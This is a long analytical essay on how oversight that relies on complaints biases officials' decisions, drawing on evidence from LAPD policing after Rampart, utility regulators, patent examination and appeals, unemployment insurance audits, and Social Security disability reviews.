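None of this proves that real agencies ignore complaints or work slowly for these reasons, because understaffing or indifference would look much the same from outside. The official's temptation to give in is the part of the model that is easier to test.

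### When applicants want the right answer

Complaints work much better when the applicant wants what the employer wants. In another example from the 2004 paper, a patient considering a heart bypass wants the operation only if the disease warrants it. If patients can tell whether it does, they will object to a needless operation as readily as to a wrongful refusal, so officials can't safely approve operations just to avoid complaints. If officials are again right 80% of the time and every complaint is investigated, an official who goes against their own judgement has an 80% chance of a penalty, compared with 20% for one who follows it. The employer doesn't need to check cases without a complaint, because in those cases the decision was right.

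Prendergast concludes from this contrast that if applicants can be trusted to complain about every error, they can also be trusted to choose for themselves, and no official is needed. Officials therefore end up with the jobs for which complaints are a poor form of oversight. This argument assumes that applicants know the right answer, which patients often don't. Patients may want the treatment a good doctor would recommend but still need the doctor to tell them which one that is.

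In the model, also, only the applicant can complain, so it doesn't suit disputes with a well-informed opponent, such as lawsuits over money. Prendergast thinks it suits cases such as a police officer failing to arrest a drug dealer.

### Rampart and two changes of policy

In the late 1990s, it emerged that members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area of Los Angeles had been committing crimes. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions, and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) paid $125 million to settle lawsuits.

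*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines what officers did when the Los Angeles Police Department changed how it handled complaints. From 1998, every complaint went to Internal Affairs, the division that investigates officers. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. The department fired 60 officers in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.

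Even an unfounded complaint could hurt an officer, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. Many also believed that gang members were coordinating complaints to hold back effective officers. These conditions were harsher than those in the 2003 model, where an investigation never harms an official who was right.

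People can also complain about an officer who does too little, but they rarely do. Drug dealing usually has no victim who would call the police. Victims of other crimes can seldom tell whether an officer tried, since only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest anyway. In early 2005 the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most of the others concerned procedural errors, such as miscounting a suspect's money.

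The strict policy ended because the department couldn't keep up with it. In November 2002 the monitor of a court-supervised reform agreement warned that the backlog of complaints was damaging morale and endangering the other reforms. Five days later the department announced a new process, under which commanding officers could classify minor complaints as non-disciplinary. It didn't publicise the change. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002, 1,325 in the first half of 2003 and 916 in the first half of 2006, although the public and the department's own staff were still making more than 5,000 complaints a year.

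### Arrests fell and then recovered

Officers called the safest way to work under the strict policy "drive and wave", which meant cruising past in a patrol car without getting out. An independent panel that reviewed the Rampart scandal reported that many officers would act only on radio calls, so that they never had to justify approaching someone.

Prendergast's main measure is arrests divided by recorded crimes. His comparison group is the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices much of the surrounding county and did not change its complaint policy.

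| | Change from 1998 to 2002 | Level in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD, arrests per crime, all crimes | down 40% | back to the 1998 level |
| LAPD, arrests per crime, serious crimes | down 29% | 14% below 1998 |
| LAPD, narcotics arrests | down about 45% | back to the 1998 level |
| Sheriff's Department, arrests per crime, all crimes | within 4% | within 4% of 1998 |

The fall affected 17 of the LAPD's 18 stations. Arrests per crime showed no comparable fall and recovery at the nine Sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory, and neither did arrests inside the city by the FBI, the California Highway Patrol and other agencies. A change in the local drug trade or in the courts would probably have affected at least some of these agencies too.

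Prendergast also compared the two departments station by station, for serious crimes other than aggravated assault. The LAPD's arrest rate from 1999 to 2002 was about a quarter lower than the comparison implied when every type of crime at every station counted equally, but only 12% lower when common crimes counted for more. These estimates leave out minor crimes and include 1999, before most of the fall. Still, they suggest that 40% overstates how much less often the police solved a typical burglary or theft.

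After the department relaxed its policy, officers became more active in other ways. They recorded about 587,000 street stops in 2002 and 869,000 in 2004. Some of that increase may be due to better record-keeping, because the requirement to document stops was new.

### Other reasons for the swing

The scandal itself might have discouraged officers or made the public less willing to help them, regardless of the complaint policy. Prendergast replies that the scandal happened in 1997 and 1998, but arrests didn't fall much until 2000. He attributes the delay to the slow complaints process, since officers needed time to see what was happening to their colleagues.

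The dates are less helpful than this suggests, because arrests also fell just when outside pressure on the police was at its height. Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) write in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* that the scandal culminated in 1999, and the US Department of Justice announced in May 2000 that it had enough evidence to sue the city.

A better argument comes from the six days of unrest in 1992, after a jury acquitted four LAPD officers over the beating of Rodney King. Arrests per serious crime fell by 18% afterwards, compared with 39% between 1998 and 2002. Public anger can evidently reduce arrests, but the fall was smaller in the earlier crisis, when the public was much angrier.

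The recovery after 2002 is stronger evidence than the fall, because no new scandal had occurred and the public didn't know the policy had changed. The reform agreement was also adding rules about force and paperwork for street stops, which should have made officers more cautious.

But the department also changed chiefs. Bernard Parks ran it during the strict years, and William Bratton presented the new complaints process in 2002. A chief who wanted more active policing could have raised arrests even if the department had kept treating complaints the same way, and Prendergast does not test this possibility.

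The rules barred commanders from using the new category for complaints of unauthorised force, discrimination or dishonesty. Yet upheld complaints of all kinds fell sharply, including those for serious misconduct, and the penalties for those still upheld became lighter. The department was evidently treating its officers more leniently in ways that the new rule doesn't explain. This was still a relaxation of complaint handling, but it probably came with other changes in management.

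More than 90% of officers in a 2003 survey agreed that the threat of complaints stopped police from being proactive. The share who said that complaints had damaged their career fell from 58% in 1999 to 23% in 2009. Officers who dislike a policy have a motive to say that it prevents them from working, so these answers deserve somewhat less weight. A comparison of officers who had many open complaints with colleagues who had few, under the same chief, would be better evidence that complaints reduce proactive policing.

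Narcotics arrests provide another test, but the result is less clear. If victims' complaints help keep officers active, arrests should have fallen much further for crimes without victims, such as narcotics crimes, than for others. In one of Prendergast's comparisons, they fell by 40% for narcotics and 34% for other crimes. He takes the small gap to mean that victims had little influence over any kind of policing, but it would also be small if officers had pulled back for a reason unrelated to complaints.

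The evidence that officers withdrew and later returned is strong. Complaint handling was probably a major cause, but the study can't show how much of the 40% it accounts for.

### Did crime rise?

The early findings sounded much worse than the later ones. *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an article from Prendergast's own business school, Chicago Booth, quotes him saying that the crime rate had "gone way up" because the police weren't confronting criminals. With more years of data, Prendergast takes no position on total crime. Serious crime in Los Angeles did rise between 1999 and 2002, but the city doesn't stand out from the rest of California or from neighbouring cities.

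The evidence on assaults against officers has also changed direction. Chicago Booth reports that assaults had fallen 30% by the end of 2001, which would fit a force avoiding confrontation. The 2021 study finds that they rose, from an average of 560 a year before 2000 to 840 a year from 2000 to 2002. Prendergast suggests that suspects may have felt freer to fight back, or that officers reported more assaults to protect themselves against complaints. Because either a rise or a fall can fit the theory, the number of assaults is a weak test of it.

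The case is stronger for homicide. Killings rose 49% in the LAPD's area between 1998 and 2002, while they stayed level in the Sheriff's Department's area. Over the next four years, they fell 35% in the LAPD's area and rose slightly in the Sheriff's. Prendergast argues that an effect on crime is most plausible for homicide, because criminals could notice the drop in arrests. Homicide arrests fell from 1.08 to 0.67 per killing, whereas the chance of an arrest for burglary fell from 17% to 12%.

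This evidence has two problems. Homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area than in the Sheriff's before 1998, so the two areas were already on different paths. Much of the variation was also in gang killings. A gang war can raise the number of murders and, if witnesses are afraid to talk, lower the share that end in an arrest. So the police may have made fewer arrests per killing partly because there were more hard-to-solve killings. An effect on homicide is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on arrests.

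### The case for strict complaint handling

The LAPD had reason to tighten its complaint policy. Its officers had put people in prison on evidence that was later discredited, and weak supervision had made this possible. A commentary on the legal website FindLaw blames the department for delaying a computer system to track problem officers, which reformers had proposed after the King beating. Fear of complaints may lead officers to ignore some drug deals, but it may also deter them from beating suspects.

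The data give this some support. Officers' use of force, relative to the number of serious crimes, rose by more than a third after the department relaxed its policy. There was no significant change at the Sheriff's Department until 2006. Comparable records begin only in 2001, so they can't show whether force fell when the strict policy began. Chicago Booth reports that police shootings fell by 45% in 1998, two years before the main fall in arrests, so officers may have become more careful with their guns before they stopped engaging with suspects. But that figure covers a single year and isn't compared with other police forces.

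Some of the lost arrests may also have been bad ones. *Drive and Wave* counts arrests but does not track their outcomes in court, so a wrongful arrest adds as much to the arrest rate as a justified one. Prendergast acknowledges that if excessive force produces extra arrests, a fall in arrests can be an improvement.

He builds this into a second model, in which an officer can drive past, deal with a suspect lawfully or use excessive force. Some fear of suspects' complaints leads an officer to act lawfully instead of using excessive force. Too much fear makes driving past the best choice, because even a lawful encounter can escalate or look bad in an investigation. How much fear it takes to make an officer drive past depends on whether anyone will hold the officer to account for doing nothing.

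The department hardly struck a careful balance after the strict policy. From 2007 to 2009 it upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling and 36 of 2,869 complaints of unauthorised force. Complaints that usually came from within the department, such as those about avoidable car crashes, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Part of this gap must arise because crashes leave physical evidence, while insults often leave only two conflicting accounts. But the employer in the 2003 model ignores only some valid complaints to keep officials honest, one in twenty in the example above. It is hard to believe that none of the 800 profiling complaints was valid.

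The two policies harm different people. Someone an officer mistreats knows who did it, but the people who suffer when officers drive past are harder to identify. Both groups may live in the same neighbourhoods. Arrest rates fell most in heavily Hispanic areas, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

Prendergast says his results are not an argument against police reform. He proposes keeping suspects' complaints and adding random checks of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up properly, so that doing nothing would also be risky. Rewarding arrests alone would be simpler, but it would encourage false arrests and the use of force. He also doubts that video would fully solve the problem. Body cameras make suspects' complaints more credible, which could restrain a violent officer but could also give a cautious one another reason to stay in the car.

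### Utility regulators who avoid criticism

The Los Angeles evidence comes from one city and mostly from one economist. But Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, found a similar pattern among the commissioners whom American states appoint or elect to regulate electricity companies. When a company's costs fall, the commissioners can open a formal review to bring its prices down. The company will protest loudly if a review turns out to be unjustified, but will say nothing if the commissioners fail to open one when they should.

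In Leaver's model, commissioners want to do a good job but also want to look competent. Able ones don't mind the scrutiny of a review. Less able ones sometimes leave prices alone so that nobody exposes their mistakes. Reputation matters more to people who will soon need another job, so commissioners with short terms should open fewer reviews. The more familiar theory that companies corrupt their regulators predicts fewer reviews under long terms, because corrupt relationships take time to develop.

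Leaver tested these predictions against records on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Extending a term from five years to six raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most and close to zero for those whose costs had risen most, as the model predicts.

An extra year in office was also associated with household electricity prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. For a home with average American electricity use, that would save about $7 a year. Leaver's estimate of about $20 assumes that a home uses some 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the average.

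The records often don't show whether the company or the commission asked for the review, which is a serious gap. Companies ask for reviews to raise prices, so a count of all reviews mixes tough decisions with requests from the industry. The lower prices make it unlikely that company requests explain the result. Another explanation may be that commissioners with longer terms know their jobs better, but Leaver points out that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners would have lost any experience.

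Only five states changed their term lengths during the period, and the difference between them and states that kept long terms is weakly significant. The study therefore modestly supports the idea that officials avoid decisions that attract complaints, and its evidence is more relevant to public embarrassment than to formal investigations. Leaver's suggested remedies include funding consumer groups that could object when regulators are too soft, and independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as mistakes.

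## Patent appeals that only refused applicants can bring

A US patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed number of years. An examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office decides whether each invention is new, useful, not obvious, properly described, and of a kind that patents can cover. If the examiner refuses the application, the applicant can appeal to a board inside the office and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has handled all patent appeals since 1982. If the examiner grants the patent, the applicant has no reason to appeal, and nobody else can appeal by this route. In the year to September 2010, the board received 12,380 appeals over refused applications and at most 96 in which a rival or opponent could have contested a grant, according to figures in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?* (Ouellette,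 2011).

An undeserved patent is an error in the applicant's favour. It harms competitors who pay for a licence or stay out of the market, and customers who pay higher prices. Most of them have never heard of the application.

### How refusals could loosen the law

Prendergast's officials approve doubtful requests because refusals bring complaints. In *Patent Inflation* (2011), the legal scholar Jonathan Masur applies similar reasoning to the patent office. He argues that one-sided appeals also loosen the law, so that inventions that once fell short begin to qualify.

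In his account, the office's managers gain little from holding applicants to the court's exact standard, which they didn't write. Losing an appeal harms their reputation, and even winning one uses up fees that could have paid for more examiners. They therefore prefer to grant any patent that the court might plausibly allow. They can't grant everything, because Congress and industry would object, but most of the applications they still refuse ask for more than existing law allows.

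Three judges hear a typical appeal, and the court's judges differ widely on patents. In a count Masur cites, the share of each judge's votes that favoured a patent's validity ranged from 33% to 76%. Most panels will uphold a refusal, and because existing law already supports that result, their decisions leave the law unchanged. But occasionally an applicant draws two lenient judges. If they allow the patent on a new reading of the law, they set a precedent for later judges, and the office becomes more lenient to avoid reversal.

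Suppose each invention has a score out of 100 for how far it goes beyond what was already known, and the law requires 60. The office allows a margin of 5 points, so it grants a patent to any invention that scores 55 or more.

1. An invention scores 58. The office grants the patent, although the law doesn't allow it, and nobody appeals.
2. An invention scores 54. The office refuses, the applicant appeals, and three typical judges uphold the refusal. The standard stays at 60.
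3. Another invention scores 54. This applicant draws two lenient judges, who allow the patent. Their precedent pulls the standard down to 57.
4. The office lowers its own threshold to 52 to keep its margin. It now grants a patent for an invention that scores 53.
5. An invention scores 51, and the office refuses. Allowing it would take the judges 6 points below the standard, the same distance as in case 3, so another lenient panel can lower the standard again.

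A strict panel can't easily undo this. It would need an appeal over an invention that meets the current standard, and such appeals are rare because the office grants nearly all of those applications. Strict judges could announce a tougher rule in a case where the invention clearly fails the current standard, but they would be departing from precedent without changing the result.

Because a panel needs two votes to decide a case, the standard can't drift beyond what the second most lenient judge on the court would accept.

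Undeserved patents can still reach the court if the owner sues someone for using the invention and the defendant argues that the patent is invalid. Masur considers these infringement suits too slow and rare to worry the office much. The typical decision comes 8.6 years after the grant, and in 2010 the office granted more than 1,100 patents for each such case the Federal Circuit decided. He also expects the suits to push the law equally in both directions, because people tend to settle when they know who will win, which leaves the court with close cases. A 1998 study found that its judges upheld 52% of the patents they considered.

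As further support, he notes that the court has reversed only about 15% of the refusals appealed since 1982, compared with about 20% of civil judgments generally. We would expect a low rate from an office that refuses only hopeless applications, but an office that makes few mistakes could have the same rate.

### Repeated defeats over genes and software

Rai (2011), in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, doubts that the office fears the court this much. In 1993 the office argued that a gene's sequence was obvious once scientists knew the protein it coded for and a general method of finding such genes. It lost, then lost again in 1995 with much the same argument in another case. It also lost two cases about software, in 1989 and 1994, and several about how examiners may show that an invention is obvious. An office that mainly wanted to avoid reversal would have given up sooner. Rai suggests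 that workload gave it a reason to persist, because lenient rules attract more dubious applications.

In his reply, *Inflation Indicators*, Masur points out that an office with thousands of examiners can't adjust to a ruling at once and will sometimes contradict itself. The office was already granting many gene and software patents before its second defeat in each field. This is a fair answer about stray examiners but a weaker one about the 1994 software case, in which senior officials had enlarged the office's own appeal panel to make sure it refused the patent. They evidently cared enough about the rule to risk losing in court.

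Other agencies have also pushed the office to be stricter. The National Institutes of Health worried that patents on gene fragments would obstruct research, and in 2001 the office adopted guidelines that let it refuse claims to fragments with no known function. Masur replies that managers who care about their reputation will respond to pressure from any powerful body. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because either leniency or strictness could fit it, depending on who is pressing the office.

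Rai's examples do support the other half of the argument, since the gene and software rulings show the court loosening the law in appeals over refusals. They also show that the law can tighten again. In 2007 the Supreme Court made it easier to show that an invention is obvious. The office used that ruling to bring a test case about genes, and in 2009 the Federal Circuit abandoned its 1990s position. The test case was itself an appeal by a refused applicant, so upholding a refusal can change the law.

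### Few reversals, and rarely cited

Ouellette, by contrast, accepts that the office grants patents too readily but doubts that refused applicants' appeals have changed the law much. She read the 324 Federal Circuit rulings on patentability that she could find from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010. Only 25 reversed or set aside a refusal, even counting cases where the office had granted a patent and then rejected it on re-examination. None of the 25 made more than a minor change to the law. They averaged 70 citations each, compared with 149 for the whole sample, and 74 other rulings were cited favourably more often than any of them.

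She also points out that the two main rulings in Masur's case study of business-method patents don't fit his mechanism. The 1998 ruling that opened the way for such patents came from a dispute over a patent the office had already granted. The 2008 ruling upheld a refusal.

Masur answers that reversals should be rare if the office is trying to avoid them. Other rulings may matter more individually, but he expects them to push the law in both directions, so a few reversals that all push the same way could still shift it. This reasoning is sound if each reversal moves the law at least a little, because random movements tend to cancel out while small movements in one direction add up. But Ouellette found hardly any reversals that moved the law.

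He also uses one of her own figures against her. Ten of the more than 70 Federal Circuit cases on patentability in a leading textbook were reversals of refusals. He puts that share at 13%, compared with 8% of her sample. Ten cases are little evidence, although the textbook's cases could come from the court's whole history, while her sample covers five years.

Timing is another difficulty for the theory. The court that heard these appeals before 1982 reviewed only refusals, so if one-sided appeals loosen the law, it should have loosened at least as fast then. Masur replies that all the judges of the old court sat together, so no applicant could draw a lenient panel. This is a good answer, and it implies that having all the judges hear each appeal would slow the loosening even if only refused applicants could appeal.

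Ouellette thinks infringement suits are a more likely source of drift. Courts presume that a granted patent is valid, and a defendant must prove otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence", for which she uses 75% certainty as an illustration. Under that standard, the patents in close cases are probably invalid. When the court upholds one, the ruling becomes a precedent for new applications, even though an examiner needs much less proof to refuse a patent than a court needs to cancel it. The court treated an earlier decision differently because of this gap in only one of the 324 rulings. Masur doubts that judges apply the two standards differently in practice.

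She also thinks two Supreme Court decisions did more to loosen the law than anything specific to the Federal Circuit. They allowed patents on a genetically engineered bacterium in 1980 and a computer-controlled process for curing rubber in 1981. Both cases began with refusals, however, so applicants' appeals contributed to those changes too.

Masur proposed a test that neither critic carried out. If he is right, the rules about what deserves a patent should have loosened more than rules that matter only in infringement suits, such as those on extra damages for deliberate copying. That result would help to distinguish his theory from the simpler view that the court favours patent owners, since a biased court would probably loosen both kinds of rule. It wouldn't distinguish his theory from Ouellette's, because the presumption of validity also affects only what deserves a patent. For now, the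 gene and software cases show that one-sided appeals can loosen a rule, but the evidence that such appeals caused the general loosening after 1982 is weak.

### Examiners who run out of time

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman have stronger evidence that the office grants too many patents, and it suggests the cause is workload rather than fear of the court. A grant ends the matter, but a refusal often doesn't, because the applicant can revise the application and try again. In *Does the U.S. Patent & Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), they reasoned that an overstretched office could save itself work by granting more patents in fields where refused applicants usually come back. They used the differences between fields as a natural experiment and found that the office favoured grants where it had the most repeat work to avoid.

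*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that cut the time allowed for each application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

An examiner's promotion doesn't change the court or its rules, so fear of reversal is unlikely to explain that result. The fear may still contribute, since an examiner with less time will be less sure that a refusal is right. An unpublished study that Masur mentions also fits the workload explanation. It found that approvals peak in September, when the office's accounting year ends and examiners receive bonuses for finished cases.

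This evidence supports his premise that the office grants too many patents, but suggests a different reason for it. If examiners grant weak patents because they are short of time, giving opponents a right of appeal may correct some of those patents without making later examinations more careful. The two studies measure what examiners did under the law, so they don't show whether the law itself drifted.

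### Letting opponents challenge a patent

Masur's main remedy is to let outsiders challenge patents at the patent office and appeal to the Federal Circuit if they lose. He considers the appeal essential because without it, the office would hear better arguments against a patent but could still avoid an appeal by siding with the owner.

The America Invents Act of 2011 created a procedure of this kind, called inter partes review, which Miller, Bernardes and colleagues (2026) describe in *Balancing the Scales or Undercutting Quality Control?* Anyone except the owner can ask the office's appeal board to review a granted patent. The challenger must first show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements of what it covers. If the review goes ahead, three administrative judges decide whether the claims are valid, and the losing side can appeal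 to the Federal Circuit.

Challengers have used the new procedure more than Masur expected. They filed 1,812 petitions in 2017 alone and 12,607 by 2021, compared with 1,919 requests in the 13 years of the procedure it replaced. Masur had expected few because the act kept a rule that stops unsuccessful challengers from raising the same points again in court. In the first year, the board agreed to review more than three quarters of the patents in these petitions and rejected most of the claims it examined. A former chief judge of the Federal Circuit compared the board to a death squad. But challengers pick patents they expect to defeat, so a high rate of cancellation doesn't show that most patents are invalid or that the board is biased.

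The review can consider only whether an invention was new and non-obvious in light of earlier patents and publications. It therefore can't correct drift in the rules about what kinds of things people can patent, which Masur's theory also covers and which is the subject of his case study on software and business methods.

Review of a granted patent also still depends on someone objecting. One challenger pays for the case, while everyone who wants to use the technology benefits if the patent is invalidated. Miller and colleagues argue that this leads to too few challenges, and that a cheaper procedure reduces the problem. Ouellette reports that in 2011 the median cost of a major infringement suit was $5 million for each side, compared with $200,000 for the patent office's older challenge procedure, including an appeal.

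#### Fewer reviews from 2025

Patent owners complained that large companies were filing repeated petitions to wear them down. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the office could decline to review a patent even when the challenger had a good case, and the board began rejecting petitions that duplicated a lawsuit or another review. By 2020 it was accepting 56% of petitions.

Miller and colleagues examined all 10,159 decisions on whether to review patents in petitions filed from 2013 to 2021, and found little harm from the board's practice of turning away petitions at its discretion. In 96% of the cases turned away this way, another challenge or lawsuit over the same patent was already under way. Among the patents in the study, the rates at which validity went to trial and patents failed stayed about the same. Some challengers may never have filed because they expected the board to turn them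 away, and the data can't include them.

The Biden administration made it easier for strong challenges to go ahead, but the office withdrew those changes in February 2025. In March its acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took over deciding whether to reject petitions at the office's discretion. In October a new director, John Squires, announced that he would decide himself which reviews went ahead, in consultation with at least three of the board's judges. The office also began to reject challenges to patents more than six years old on the ground that their owners had come to rely on them. By 2026 it was rejecting most petitions without considering whether the patent was valid. Miller and colleagues, who defend the earlier practice, expect patent quality to suffer now that the office also rejects some petitions when no other case is pending.

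These changes bring back much of the original imbalance. The owner can appeal if the board reviews a patent and cancels it, but the challenger has no ordinary appeal if the director declines to review it. A director who wanted to avoid reversal would therefore be safest turning petitions away, much as Masur's managers were safest granting patents. Challengers can still argue in court that a patent is invalid if its owner sues them, but the 2011 act was meant to spare them the expense of doing so.

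### Why prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal

Masur compares patent appeals with American criminal trials, where Stith expected one-sided appeals to shift the rules in a similar way. But in criminal trials the imbalance is deliberate. The US Constitution forbids the state to try someone twice for the same offence, because otherwise it could keep prosecuting a person until it won. An acquittal is therefore final even if the judge misread the law.

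Patent applicants don't need protection in the way criminal defendants do. The appeal system favours applicants because a grant leaves no losing party to appeal, and Congress gave the Federal Circuit jurisdiction over infringement appeals partly to offset this imbalance. Unlike an acquittal, an undeserved patent also gives its owner rights against people who took no part in the case.

Even in criminal law, the reason for making acquittals final doesn't justify leaving errors of law uncorrected. After a Crown Court acquittal in England and Wales, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to rule on a point of law. The ruling can correct the law for later trials without changing the acquittal.

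## Benefit decisions and exam grades: looking for errors in both directions

Some public bodies look for errors themselves, unlike the patent office, which waits for somebody to object even when opponents can challenge a patent. American states do this every week for unemployment insurance, which replaces part of the wages of people who have lost their jobs.

### Sampling payments and refusals

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance scheme under federal rules, and the US Department of Labor requires nearly all of them to investigate a random sample of the benefits they pay. The department's *UI Payment Integrity* puts the total at about 24,000 cases a year, with 360 in each of the ten states with the fewest claims and 480 in each of the others.

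States also sample the people they refuse. According to O'Rourke's *Workers Denied* (2025), investigators in each state check at least 150 refusals a year in each of three categories. A monetary denial means the worker did not earn enough, or work enough hours, in the period that counts. A separation denial concerns how the job ended, such as the worker quitting without a good reason. A nonseparation denial covers most other grounds, such as not looking for work.

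Investigators start with the case file but also interview people and collect new evidence, so they can find mistakes that the file alone would not reveal. They check only the ground on which the state refused the claim. If a state wrongly decided that someone had earned too little, the refusal counts as wrongful even if that person had also quit without a good reason. Some of the wrongful denials in the figures may therefore involve people who would have been refused benefits for another reason.

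The payment figures below come from the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The monetary denial figure comes from O'Rourke, and the other denial figures come from the department's *Building Resilience* (2025).

| Error | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid too much | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.65% of dollars paid |
| Paid too little | July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.50% of dollars paid |
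| Wrongful monetary denial | 2023 | 11.26% of such denials |
| Wrongful separation denial | 2022 | 12.4% of such denials |
| Wrongful nonseparation denial | 2022 | 11.6% of such denials |

States overpaid 25 dollars for every dollar they underpaid, but this ratio makes the system look more generous than it is, because the underpayment figure covers only people who received something. People whom the state wrongly refused don't appear in a sample of payments. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study, which estimated that wrongful denials cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits paid. If that is still roughly true, the ratio falls from 25 to less than four.

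According to Vroman's *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, the department began random audits of payments in 1987 but did not sample refusals until a trial in five states in 1997 and 1998. An audit of payments alone can find undeserved grants but not undeserved refusals, so it is as one-sided as a system of appeals, but in the opposite direction.

### What the states would see without an audit

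If states relied on appeals, they would hear from some of the workers they refused and from some former employers, who can contest a claim and whose taxes pay for most unemployment benefits. *Employment & Training Administration*, an entry on a federal website about payment errors, lists the leading causes of overpayment as claimants not looking for work as the rules require, misreporting new earnings, and having left their jobs for a disqualifying reason. A former employer usually knows why a worker left, but would rarely know about the worker's job search or new earnings.

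O'Rourke's figures on the 1.43 million monetary denials in 2023 show that studying only reopened denials would be misleading. In about 103,000 cases, the state had recalculated the worker's entitlement before the audit, but without using the more recent period of wages that most states try when wages in the usual period are too low. Of these denials, 56% were wrongful. In about 966,000 other cases, the state had not recalculated the entitlement, and only 6% of the denials were wrongful.

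The untouched cases contained about 60,000 wrongful denials, slightly more than the 58,000 among the recalculated ones, because there were so many untouched cases. Studying only the recalculated cases would give the false impression that states got most of their refusals wrong. States can start a recalculation themselves, so it differs from an appeal, but O’Rourke suggests that workers who spot a mistake in their recorded wages may prompt some recalculations.

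The department also publishes an adjusted rate that excludes wrongful denials corrected before the audit, either on appeal or by the state itself. The gap between the two rates shows how many wrongful denials the ordinary process corrects, a number that was assumed in the example of 10,000 decisions. The gap is somewhat too small because some workers win their appeals after the audit is finished.

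A random sample can also find errors that nobody would complain about because they made no difference. In California, 97% of monetary denials in 2023 contained an error, but only 26% were wrongful. In most of the other faulty denials, officials had mishandled the check of more recent wages, but the worker would not have qualified on those wages either. Georgia's rate of wrongful monetary denials was higher, at 35%, though the sample had only 146 cases, so the figure could be off by about eight percentage points. Nearly all of Georgia's errors came from incorrect wage records, so the state could learn what to fix even from this small sample.

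### Why the overpayments continue

Nearly four decades of audits have not made the payments more accurate. The overpayment rate was 9.70% in 2004, peaked at 21.07% in 2022, and was 12.65% in 2025.

Part of the reason is that the rate depends on the rules as well as on how well officials apply them. States with stricter job-search rules tend to record more overpayments, so a state could raise its error rate by tightening those rules while paying the same people. Federal law also requires states to pay promptly on the information they have, and later information shows that some of those payments were wrong. The department classifies about four fifths of the dollars overpaid in 2025 as outside its control.

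It also has little power over the states that make the payments. It can threaten to cut off a state's administrative grants and its employers' federal tax credits, but says it has no meaningful penalty short of that.

The audit also helps few of the workers whom states wrongly refuse benefits. Investigators examined about 7,500 of the 1.43 million monetary denials in 2023, so almost everyone else with a valid complaint still had to raise it themselves.

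### Checking the judges who said yes

Social Security disability benefits, which support people too ill or injured to work, had the opposite problem in the late 1970s. A state agency makes the first decision. A claimant it refuses can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Social Security Administration. If the judge also refuses, the claimant can ask the Administration's Appeals Council to review the decision. A claimant who wins has no reason to ask for a review.

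The Appeals Council once reviewed every judge's decision but stopped in the mid-1970s, according to *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. State agencies then began to refuse more claims, more people appealed, and judges approved more of them. In 1980 Congress passed an amendment, proposed by Senator Henry Bellmon, that required the Social Security Administration to start reviewing judges' decisions on its own initiative. One of Congress's concerns was that only refusals were subject to review, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington later noted in *WC v. Heckler* (1986).

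The agency concentrated on approvals, although the amendment did not require it to. From October 1981, it reviewed every approval by judges who approved at least 70% of their cases. These 106 judges made up about 13% of the total.

Louis Hays, the official in charge, had some good reasons for this. Claimants were already asking for reviews of many refusals, and a study had found that the Council would have changed more approvals by judges with high approval rates than by other judges. If complaints already catch one kind of error, it makes sense to spend the audit budget on the other. But refusals that nobody had appealed also had problems, and the agency's own working group had advised in 1980 that the reviews should include some refusals to avoid biased decisions.

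#### How the score favoured refusals

The agency decided whether to keep judges under review based on how often the Appeals Council corrected their approvals, and did not count mistaken refusals. At first, a judge had to get this rate down to 5% for three months in a row to leave the programme.

Suppose a judge hears 100 claims. Sixty clearly qualify, 20 clearly don't, and the other 20 are so close that either decision has an even chance of being wrong. If the judge approves all the close cases, ten of the 80 approvals are mistaken, for a score of 12.5%. If the judge refuses them all, none of the 60 approvals are mistaken, for a score of zero.

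Both judges get ten cases wrong, but the one who refuses the close cases has an approval rate of 60% and a perfect score, while the one who approves them has an approval rate of 80% and stays under review. Only approvals could lower a judge's score, so a cautious judge had a reason to refuse, which is the reverse of the incentive in Prendergast's model.

In mid-1983 the agency began to include unappealed refusals by judges whose refusals the Council often agreed to review. This could have given judges a reason to be careful in both directions, but the agency did not tell most of them.

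#### The judges sue

The judges' professional association sued in 1983. Its members argued that the agency was pressing them to turn down claimants in close cases, and one testified that he felt compelled to practise "defensive adjudication". Hays had warned that judges who did not improve might face "other steps", which they took to include dismissal. He had called a fall in approvals "good news", and his performance plan included a goal of reducing them. Hays denied that cutting approvals was the aim, but said that better decisions would probably lead to fewer approvals.

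In September 1984 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), found no evidence that any judge had consciously given in to pressure from the agency, but thought it common sense that the pressure may have influenced some close cases, especially those that depended on subjective judgements. The court criticised the agency for creating "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness", but ruled in its favour because a new official had ended the targeting in June. The court considered a random sample of approvals and unappealed refusals a fairer way to check accuracy.

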